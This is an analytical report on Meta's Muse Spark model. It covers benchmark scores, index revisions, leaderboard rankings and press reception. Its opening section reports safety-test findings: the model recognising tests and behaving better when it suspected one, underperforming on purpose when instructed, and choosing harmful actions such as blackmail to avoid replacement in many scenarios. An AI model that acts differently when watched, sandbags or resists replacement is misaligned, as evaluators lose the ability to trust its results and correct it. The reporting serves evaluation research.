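Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. It tested a near-launch version of Muse Spark for behaviors including sabotage, covert actions and deliberate underperformance. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the main finding as the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. According to Meta's launch post, the model often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was in a test. It named Apollo in some of its reasoning. Apollo could not determine whether this awareness had influenced the model's underperformance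 in its tests.

Apollo Research (2026) reports that other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, also speculated about being in a test. Meta could not compare how often different companies' models do this, because it had no access to its rivals' full reasoning.

Meta then looked for the same behaviour in its own tests of conduct. An LLM classifier flagged any sign in Muse Spark's reasoning that the model suspected a test. On average, the model expressed suspicion in 10.9% of responses and clearly recognised the test in 3.9%. The classifier also found that recognition had influenced behaviour in 5.0% of responses. Recognition can't influence more responses than it occurs in, so the finer categories are best treated as rough.

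Meta compared the responses that voiced suspicion with the rest. Three tests showed a statistically significant difference.

| Test | Measure | Share with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declines to answer | 8.5% | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Invents details of an absent image | 7.0% | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Follows the higher-priority instruction | 6.8% | 87% | 82% |

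Muse Spark behaved better on all three benchmarks when it suspected it was being tested. If suspicion caused the whole difference, its effect on the overall score is the share of responses in which the model suspected a test, multiplied by the difference in results between those responses and the rest. That is 0.085 × 26, or about 2.2 points, on AbstentionBench, about 1.3 points on CharXiv Missing Images and about 0.3 on IHEval.

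These estimates could be too high, because some questions may be so obviously contrived that they both arouse suspicion and make the right response easy, in which case suspicion would not be the cause of that response. They could also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Meta's method would miss that. Experiments on other models suggest a causal effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour.

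Meta's summary reports an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations, which makes the problem look rarer than it probably was. The 20 include tests in which the model showed no awareness. The detailed results list nine tests, two of which had only three suspicious responses each, far too few to reveal an effect. Five tests had at least 100 suspicious responses, and three of them showed an effect. The other two were versions of DeceptionBench, where Muse Spark was deceptive only 1% to 2% of the time whether or not it voiced suspicion, so there was little room for improvement.

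A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of honesty and conduct than for tests of skill. A model that recognises an honesty test can be honest until the test ends, whatever its usual behaviour, but it would still have to solve the problems in a physics exam. High scores on conduct tests are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than high scores on skill tests.

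However, a model that recognizes it is being tested can also get a lower skill score if it underperforms on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this as one of the two main risks, along with a model appearing safer than it is. Muse Spark was capable of underperforming on purpose. When Meta told it to do badly on chemistry and biology questions but answer general knowledge questions normally, its scores fell by about 32 points on the first group and less than half a point on the second.

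Meta found little sign that the model did this unprompted. In Meta's tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skill, Muse Spark voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of responses. But scores fell significantly on two of six datasets when the prompt warned the model that it was undergoing a safety evaluation with consequences for its future. Ordinary benchmarks contain no such warning, and such an effect would make Muse Spark look less capable than it was.

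A model's awareness of being tested could accompany an inflated skill score in two ways. First, the model might cheat. Hobbhahn describes models that search for the grading program during a test, which could help them pass without doing the work. Muse Spark did not cheat in any of its 100 attempts at ImpossibleBench, a coding test designed to tempt models to do so. Second, a model might recognise a test because its training data included descriptions of it. Muse Spark showed suspicion of being tested in 17.6% of responses on public tests of conduct but only 1.0% on Meta's unpublished ones. Meta suggested that the training data might have included public discussions of the tests, or that the unpublished scenarios were more realistic. If the training data explains the difference, it may have included public skill benchmarks as well, although a model can recognise a test without having seen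 its answers.

In July, Meta repeated the analysis for version 1.1 and found suspicion in 27.9% of responses. That is more than double the earlier figure, but the two are not directly comparable because Meta used a different set of tests. On DeceptionBench, which was in both sets, suspicion fell from 36% to 29%. The new average was high mainly because version 1.1 voiced suspicion in 75% of its responses on Agentic Misalignment, a test in which the model can avoid replacement only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail.

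The April model took a harmful action in 47.7% of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, and version 1.1 did so in 1.1%. Awareness of being tested explains little of that improvement, at least as far as the model's reasoning reveals it. Version 1.1 took a harmful action in just 4.1% of the cases where its reasoning showed no suspicion of a test.

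## Does the ranking hold under other tests?

The ranking mostly holds. Muse Spark also came just behind the best models on two other broad measures. Vals AI ranked it third, and Epoch AI's figures put Meta fourth among developers. But the size of the gap and the order of the models ahead of it depended heavily on which tests were used.

### The same models on a revised index

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index with version 4.1 on 16 June. The firm scored some models under both versions, so the revision is a natural experiment in how changing the test affects their scores.

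The weight of the Agents category rose from 25% to 34%, and agentic tasks now made up half of the index if Terminal-Bench is counted. The firm also replaced τ²-Bench Telecom with a banking test, Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1, and GDPval-AA, the office-work test, with a second version that allowed 250 turns per task instead of 100. It dropped IFBench, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, because the test no longer separated the best models.

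The new scores for Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published in July.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57 | 51 | −6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 43 | −9 |

Gemini's lead over Muse Spark shrank from 5 points to 3, while GPT-5.4's lead grew from 5 to 8. Rounding can't explain either change. Under version 4.0, the more exact leads were 5.0 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. The new leads must be between 2 and 4 points for Gemini and between 7 and 9 for GPT-5.4.

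Muse Spark still scored lowest of the three, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini went from a tie to five points apart. Neither announcement gives a version 4.1 score for Claude Opus 4.6, so the revision doesn't show whether Opus or Muse Spark was ahead.

The lower number does not mean that Muse Spark had become worse. Its scores on two tests the firm kept, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, were still 40% and 52%. The firm reset the scale for its office-work rating so that human work stands at 1000, so Muse Spark's new rating of 1144 is not comparable with its earlier 1427. By the Elo formula, a rating of 1144 means that judges should prefer Muse Spark's files to a human's about 70% of the time.

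### Where the nine points went

Most of Muse Spark's new score can be calculated from its published results. The table uses the April scores for the tests that did not change.

| Evaluation | Weight | Muse Spark's score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 32.2 (from a rating of 1144) | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode | 24% | 59 | 14.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 39.9 | 4.8 |
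| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 88.4 | 5.3 |
| CritPt | 6% | 11 | 0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 45 | 3.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 4% | 27 | 1.1 |

These add up to about 36 points. The other 7 must come from the long-document test AA-LCR, which has a weight of 6%, and the banking test, which has a weight of 14%. If Muse Spark answered between 60% and 80% of the long-document questions correctly, it scored about 12% to 28% on the banking test, compared with 92% on the telecom test.

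That one replacement probably explains most of the fall. In April, the two agentic tests contributed 17 points to the index if they had equal weights, or 15 if office work counted double. Under version 4.1 they contributed 8 to 10, even though their combined weight had risen.

The coding category, by contrast, contributed 14.2 points, up from 11.9, even though its weight fell slightly. Muse Spark succeeded in 45.5% of its runs on Terminal-Bench Hard, but its new coding score implies about 63% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

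The new tests also changed the gaps more than the new weights did. GPT-5.4 had led Muse Spark by about 12.5 percentage points on the original GDPval-AA. If that test made up an eighth of version 4.0, raising its weight to 20% would have added 0.075 × 12.5, or about 0.9 index points, to GPT-5.4's lead. The lead actually grew by at least 2.4 points. Gemini had trailed Muse Spark only slightly on office work, so the higher weight would have narrowed the gap between them by just 0.4 index points.

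The banking test left more room for differences between models than the telecom test had. Dropping IFBench probably also hurt Muse Spark, which Artificial Analysis had praised in April for following instructions. The switch from a single Google judge to a panel may have contributed to Gemini's large fall, but the published scores don't show how much was due to the judging and how much to the harder tasks.

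### The trap in comparing versions

Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 in July under version 4.1, eight points more than the original model's 43 under the same version. The original's score of 52 from April came from a different version, so it isn't directly comparable to the 51.

The same problem arose two months later. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) lists version 1.3 at 61 in September and version 1.2 at 57, a gain of four points. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) had given version 1.2 a score of 54 in August, so comparing the scores from each model's own report would put the gain at seven. The firm had evidently rescored the older models in between. Version 1.2's result on the banking test, for instance, had gone from 27% to 35%.

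The original model's score fell again under version 4.3.2. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists an estimated score of 31. The model had no public API, according to the same page, and this probably kept the firm from running the newer tests. Only four of the ten evaluations in version 4.3.2 had been in version 4.0 under the same name and version number. An estimate based on so little overlap is weak evidence of how Muse Spark compared with its April rivals.

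By November, the index was at version 5.0.1, and Artificial Analysis no longer used any of the April evaluations in their original form. It now used a refined set of 1,000 questions for Humanity's Last Exam, 40 of CritPt's harder problems and a revised AA-Omniscience test of 3,000 questions. These three made up 35% of the index. Some of the tests now included images, one of Muse Spark's strengths.

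### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in a different way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed set of tests and no weights chosen by hand. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the results it has collected and estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. The expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its usual form is:

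Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because every benchmark gets its own difficulty, Epoch AI can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as each model has results on at least four. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

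Epoch AI lists these values for Muse Spark and the models around it in a table that includes releases up to June 2026.

| Model | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 147.3–156.8 |

Muse Spark again ranked fourth when only each developer's best model is counted, although three more OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2 Pro) also scored higher. Muse Spark trailed GPT-5.4 by 1.65 points. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a steepness of 0.2, that gap would mean an expected score of 48% for Muse Spark and 56% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's models gained about 2.5 points between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so at that rate Muse Spark was about two months of OpenAI's progress behind.

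The intervals for the top four models overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain, though probably less so than the overlap suggests. All four intervals extend between 7 and 8 points above the estimate but only about 3 below it. This suggests that much of the uncertainty is about the top end of the scale, where an error would shift all four estimates together.

On the ECI, Muse Spark was much closer to the leaders than to GLM-5.1, whereas on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in April, it was five points behind the leaders and only about one ahead of GLM-5.1. One reason for the difference may be that Epoch AI leaves out of the ECI tests scored with Elo ratings, such as GDPval-AA, where Muse Spark did badly against GPT-5.4.

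The ECI also relies partly on self-reported results, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering ones. It tries to offset this with independent leaderboards and its own tests, and it publishes those results whatever they show.

One of these tests is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how the hardest part worked in April. Each model received 48 unpublished problems, some of which would take a specialist days. For each problem, it could run Python code and use up to a million tokens, and it had to submit a short program that returned the answer. It earned one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

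FrontierMath's Tier 4 was too small to rank models as close as Muse Spark and its rivals. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, or 18 problems. The standard error of that score is about 7 points, so another model at a similar level would have to score almost 20 points higher or lower for the gap to be clear. On the 290 easier problems, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, a gap of about 8 points would be enough.

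OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, which is a concern when comparing its models with rivals. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 7 of those 28 and 11 of the other 20, so the access did not visibly help. Errors in the test were a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. April scores come from the old version, so they can't be compared with later ones.

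### Users' votes

LMArena, the voting site at the centre of the Llama 4 dispute, had shortened its name to Arena by 2026. It turns users' votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the Elo formula.

Raw votes contain biases that have nothing to do with the quality of an answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one that Arena found in votes from ordinary chats it had turned into comparisons: users favoured the answer on the left. Arena corrected for it by adding a term to the model:

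Log-odds that A wins = rating of A − rating of B + β

β is the advantage of being on the left (here the ratings are in log-odds units). The fit estimates β from the votes together with the ratings, so the advantage no longer counts toward a model's rating.

Votes and benchmarks ranked the April models quite differently. The bank MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) shows the text leaderboard on 8 April, the day before Arena added Muse Spark. Two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were first and second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was third. GPT-5.4, which shared the lead on the Intelligence Index, was sixth at high effort and sixteenth in its standard version. A version of Grok 4.20 was fourth, although it scored below Muse Spark on the index.

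Arena added Muse Spark to its coding leaderboard on 22 April. LMArena's *Muse Spark debuts at #7 in the Code Arena* (2026) reports that the model entered in seventh place and made Meta the third-ranked lab, right behind Anthropic. Since Anthropic was one of the two labs ahead of Meta, at least one of OpenAI and Google ranked below Meta.

This is a surprisingly good result for a model whose admitted weakness was coding. The Code Arena leaderboard ranks models on web development, where a user can judge a page by how it looks and works, while Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified use automatic checks that give no credit for a polished appearance.

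Seventh place was also a debut position, which could shift as more votes came in. If a model wins half of 5,000 votes, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5 / √5000, or 0.7 percentage points, which corresponds to about 5 rating points. Its 95% margin is about ±10 points, enough to change several places on a crowded leaderboard. In July, for example, *Meta Sparks A Price War* put the sixth-placed text model 15 points behind Claude Fable 5, a gap that predicts a win rate of just 52% for Fable. Arena removed the original Muse Spark from the coding leaderboard on 18 June.

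### Vals AI

Vals AI tests models on professional work and combines the results in its Vals Index, which weights each sector by its share of the US economy. In April, the sectors were finance, coding and law, and law counted for about 8%. Like Artificial Analysis, Vals AI had access to Muse Spark as an outside tester, and it ran the model through Meta's API.

Muse Spark entered the index in third place with 65.66%, and Vals AI put it in the top tier with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Three models were ahead of it on the Intelligence Index, so at least one of them, most likely Gemini, must have been behind it here. The announcement gives no margin of error for this score, so third place is less certain than the two decimal places suggest.

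The Vals Index changed even faster than the Intelligence Index. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) records that the firm dropped the law sector on 4 May because models had become too good at the sector's only test. The firm later brought law back with harder tests, added tax and replaced most of the finance and coding tests. On 21 November, Meta's newer Muse Wonder Full scored 64.67%, a point below the original Muse Spark's result in April. Because the tests had changed, the lower score does not show that Meta made no progress in those seven months.

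Meta had nearly caught the leaders in September, when it released Muse Spark 1.3. The model's strongest setting scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only two Claude models. Rivals then released new models, and on the November Vals Index, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 70.06% and Meta's Muse Wonder Full was tenth. The nine models ahead of it came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so Meta ranked fourth among developers.

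## Why did some coverage call the model a disappointment?

Critics were disappointed mainly because Meta had spent billions of dollars to catch up with its rivals and still trailed them, most visibly at coding. More favourable writers accepted nearly all the same results but compared Muse Spark with Llama 4 instead. The disappointed critics were probably in the minority. Understanding AI (2026) described the initial reviews as "mostly positive", or at least not relentlessly negative like those for Llama 4.

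### The critical pieces

Gizmodo's *Meta's First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn't Exactly Spark Joy* called Muse Spark a significant leap over Meta's earlier models, but "not yet challenging for the top spot in most categories". It concluded that Zuckerberg's spending had moved Meta from "out of the race entirely to competing for also-ran status".

Tangermann's *First AI Model From Zuckerberg's Wildly Expensive Superintelligence Lab Flops* was harsher. The full headline adds "compared to virtually all rivals", but the article doesn't support that claim. Tangermann mentions that Artificial Analysis placed Muse Spark among the five best models it had tested, and models from xAI, Z.ai and MiniMax all scored lower on the firm's index. The main evidence for the headline is a Meta executive's remark to Bloomberg. In the body of the article, the executive admits that Muse Spark won't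 keep up with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but a photo caption adds "in some areas", which makes it a much smaller admission.

In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), a Meta executive said that Muse Spark did not mark a new state of the art but was competitive at certain tasks, including interpreting images and handling health information. Meta also acknowledged the gap in coding, so it had already conceded much of what critics wrote about the model's performance.

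In *Meta Sets the Table with Table Stakes AI*, Siegler credited Meta for that honesty and for building the model in nine months. But he thought Meta had paid far too much for what it got, writing, "You don't spend $140B a year for table stakes," the minimum a player must put down to join a game.

The three pieces overlap a good deal in their grounds.

| Ground | Gizmodo | Tangermann | Siegler |
|---|---|---|---|
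| Results below the leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of Meta's spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distrust after Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed weights | No | In passing | Yes |
| No public API | No | No | No |

Tangermann also mocked Meta's choice of examples, such as counting the calories in a cup of rice and planning a family trip to Florida. The Florida trip comes from Meta's launch post for general readers, where one agent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys and a third looks for activities for children. The complaint is fair as criticism of the marketing, but easy examples are weak evidence of how the model does on hard problems.

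### Access and trust

Some objections concerned Muse Spark's closed release rather than its performance. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) said in its headline that the model was closed source, a break with the Llama series. Siegler dismissed Meta's talk of opening future versions as "lip service", although Axios reported that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence.

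The missing API came up mainly in more balanced articles. Kahn called the limited access a "catch", and Willison (2026) noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* that even the free website required a Facebook or Instagram login. Most developers could neither download the model nor pay for it, so a higher benchmark score would not have helped them. The objection became much weaker three months later, when Meta opened a public preview. Weiss reported that Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic.

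The other common theme was distrust of Meta. Gizmodo's writer recommended taking the company's figures with "a heaping helping of salt", because of the accusations over Llama 4 and because Meta had not released a paper with the model. Kahn's verdict was favourable only if the results were independently confirmed. Artificial Analysis provided some confirmation on launch day, so distrust of Meta was a poor reason to doubt the score of 52, though a better reason to be cautious about tests that only Meta had run.

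Developers on Reddit also complained about the presentation. In a launch-day post titled *Meta just dropped a new coding model (Spark Muse)*, one user objected that Meta's benchmark chart showed all of Muse Spark's numbers in blue "even though they are worse than the comparisons". The blue probably just marked Meta's column. But charts of this kind often use colour to mark the winner, so a reader who skimmed this one could easily have thought that Muse Spark led everywhere, even though the chart included all the numbers, including the poor ones.

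The thread was on a forum for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so it is weak evidence of what developers in general thought. These users had particular reason to care about coding, and many had disliked Meta since long before Muse Spark. One commenter, with 131 upvotes, ruled out using Meta "for anything". Another, with 179, argued that Claude Opus looked worse than its rivals on benchmarks but was better at actual coding. Better benchmark results from Meta would have done little to persuade people who held that view.

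### Reports of a delay

Doubts about the model began before its release. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that Meta's first new models would be good but "more importantly will show the rapid trajectory we're on". On 12 March, the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed its next model, code-named Avocado, from March to at least May. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* attributes the delay to Avocado falling short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in logical reasoning, programming and writing.

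Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* quotes the Times report that Avocado did better than Gemini 2.5, which Google had released a year earlier, but not as well as Gemini 3.0 from November. According to the report, leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for the company's own products but had not reached a decision. Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026) cites a separate source who also placed Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.

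A Meta spokesperson answered the Times by repeating Zuckerberg's line about the rapid trajectory. One Slashdot commenter took this as proof that the model would not be good, reasoning that Meta would otherwise have talked about its quality.

Meta released the model on 8 April, less than four weeks after the report and well before May. It also did better than the leaks suggested. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 48 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index in January, below Muse Spark's 52. Meta may have improved the model in its last weeks of training, or the sources may have described an older version. The index also measures different things from Meta's internal tests and has no dedicated test of writing quality. The leaks may have been accurate, but they would have been a poor guide to the finished model.

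Muse Spark passed the Google model that had reportedly delayed it, but in February Google had released a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57.

### The favourable reading

Artificial Analysis opened its launch article with "Meta is back!" and compared Muse Spark's score of 52 with Llama 4 Maverick's 18, but added that the model's agentic performance "does not stand out". In *Muse Spark put Meta back in the AI race*, Buntz (2026) judged the model credible enough to return Meta to the top tier after the embarrassment of Llama 4.

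Meta told Axios that Muse Spark significantly narrowed the gap to its rivals, while Artificial Analysis wrote that the model "essentially closes" the gap. Meta's wording was more accurate, because Muse Spark was still five points behind the leaders.

Investors seemed pleased too. Meta's shares rose 6.5% on the day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026) and The Information. Earlier in the day, Briefing.com's *Meta moves higher on AI unveiling* (2026) had the shares up 8.04% at 12:30 in New York, and Deccan Herald reported a rise of nearly 7%.

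Not all of the 6.5% was a response to Muse Spark. The Nasdaq index, which is heavy in technology companies, rose 2.8% the same day as worries about the Iran war eased. Subtracting the market's rise leaves:

6.5 − 2.8 = 3.7 percentage points

Even that may be too much, because some shares usually swing more than the market. If Meta's shares normally moved 1.3% for every 1% move in the Nasdaq, the market would account for about 3.6 points and leave 2.9. Some of the early enthusiasm also faded, as Meta's lead over the Nasdaq shrank from about five points at midday to 3.7 by the end of the day.

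Share prices move when news differs from what investors expected. In April, investors had reason to expect little, because they had read a month earlier that the model was late and behind its rivals. Martin Peers of The Information called the release good news for this reason, adding that any meaningful delay "would have been a disaster". The rise in the share price is decent evidence that Muse Spark arrived sooner, or looked better, than investors had feared, but no evidence that it was as good as Gemini or GPT-5.4.

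### Which comparison is fair?

Since the two camps mostly agreed on the results, the choice of comparison did much of the work in their verdicts.

Muse Spark was clearly a success compared with Meta's earlier models. Llama 4 was easy to improve on, but Meta had also narrowed its gap with the best reasoning models from about 20 index points to about 5. Even Gizmodo's writer accepted that the improvement was large.

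Muse Spark fell short of the best rival overall, and "also-ran" is a harsh but defensible label for a model in fourth or fifth place. "Flops" is much harder to defend. The first rival to reach Muse Spark's level on the index was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53 and came out about nine weeks earlier. The best score in January, on version 4.0 of the index, was 51. By this measure Meta was roughly two months behind, close to the estimate from Epoch AI's index. That is a short gap for a company that had started again with a new team, though it mattered more because stronger rivals were on the way. Axios pointed to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and a coming OpenAI model code-named Spud.

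Muse Spark was also considerably weaker at coding than its overall index score suggests. Siegler thought coding was the benchmark AI companies cared about most, and Tangermann noted that Meta's rivals were competing for lucrative business customers with coding assistants.

This may not have been the right standard for Meta in April. Meta was offering the model to consumers for free, and planned to use it for things like a shopping mode that draws on data about users' interests. Few people who ask Meta AI what to buy need it to fix software. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* criticized this focus on consumers over businesses, arguing that it might limit adoption and keep Meta behind its rivals. Meta seems to have come to agree. In July, its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented the new version as a model "built for agentic tasks", with major gains in coding and tool use.

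Siegler preferred to wait and see whether people would use the model for reasons beyond Meta putting it in front of billions of them. A person who taps the assistant in WhatsApp has not chosen Muse Spark over Gemini, so large user numbers would mostly show how widely Meta could distribute a model.

### The money spent

The comparison with Meta's spending is the hardest to make properly. Siegler's figure of $140 billion a year is somewhat above the $115 billion to $135 billion that Meta planned for capital spending in 2026, according to Reuters. Muse Spark came out just over a quarter of the way through the year. If Meta spent evenly, it would have spent $31 billion to $36 billion by then, much of it on data centres and chips that would also serve later models. None of the three critics says how much Muse Spark itself cost.

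A fair comparison would also require figures for what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent on the models that scored higher. Without them, the critics could show that Meta had spent a great deal without reaching first place, but not that it had received poor value. Their complaint is stronger when limited to the $14.3 billion Scale AI deal and the huge pay packages, since Meta spent that money specifically to catch up. Ten months later it had nearly done so. Whether that is enough depends on the value of fourth place, which Siegler doubted, observing that xAI had also reached the cutting edge in record time and "it hasn't really mattered".

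Meta defended Muse Spark as only a small first model. It called the model "the first step on our scaling ladder", meaning a series of models in which each one tests the methods before the company trains a larger one. Nobody could check this in April because it was a promise about models that did not yet exist.

Meta's later releases kept its promise of a rapid trajectory, but its rivals were improving quickly as well. By September, TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* put version 1.3 at 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1. The gap to first place had also been five points in April, though on a different version of the index. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models yet as "the next step on our scaling ladder" and claimed the lead on agentic tasks,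 where the April model had been weak.
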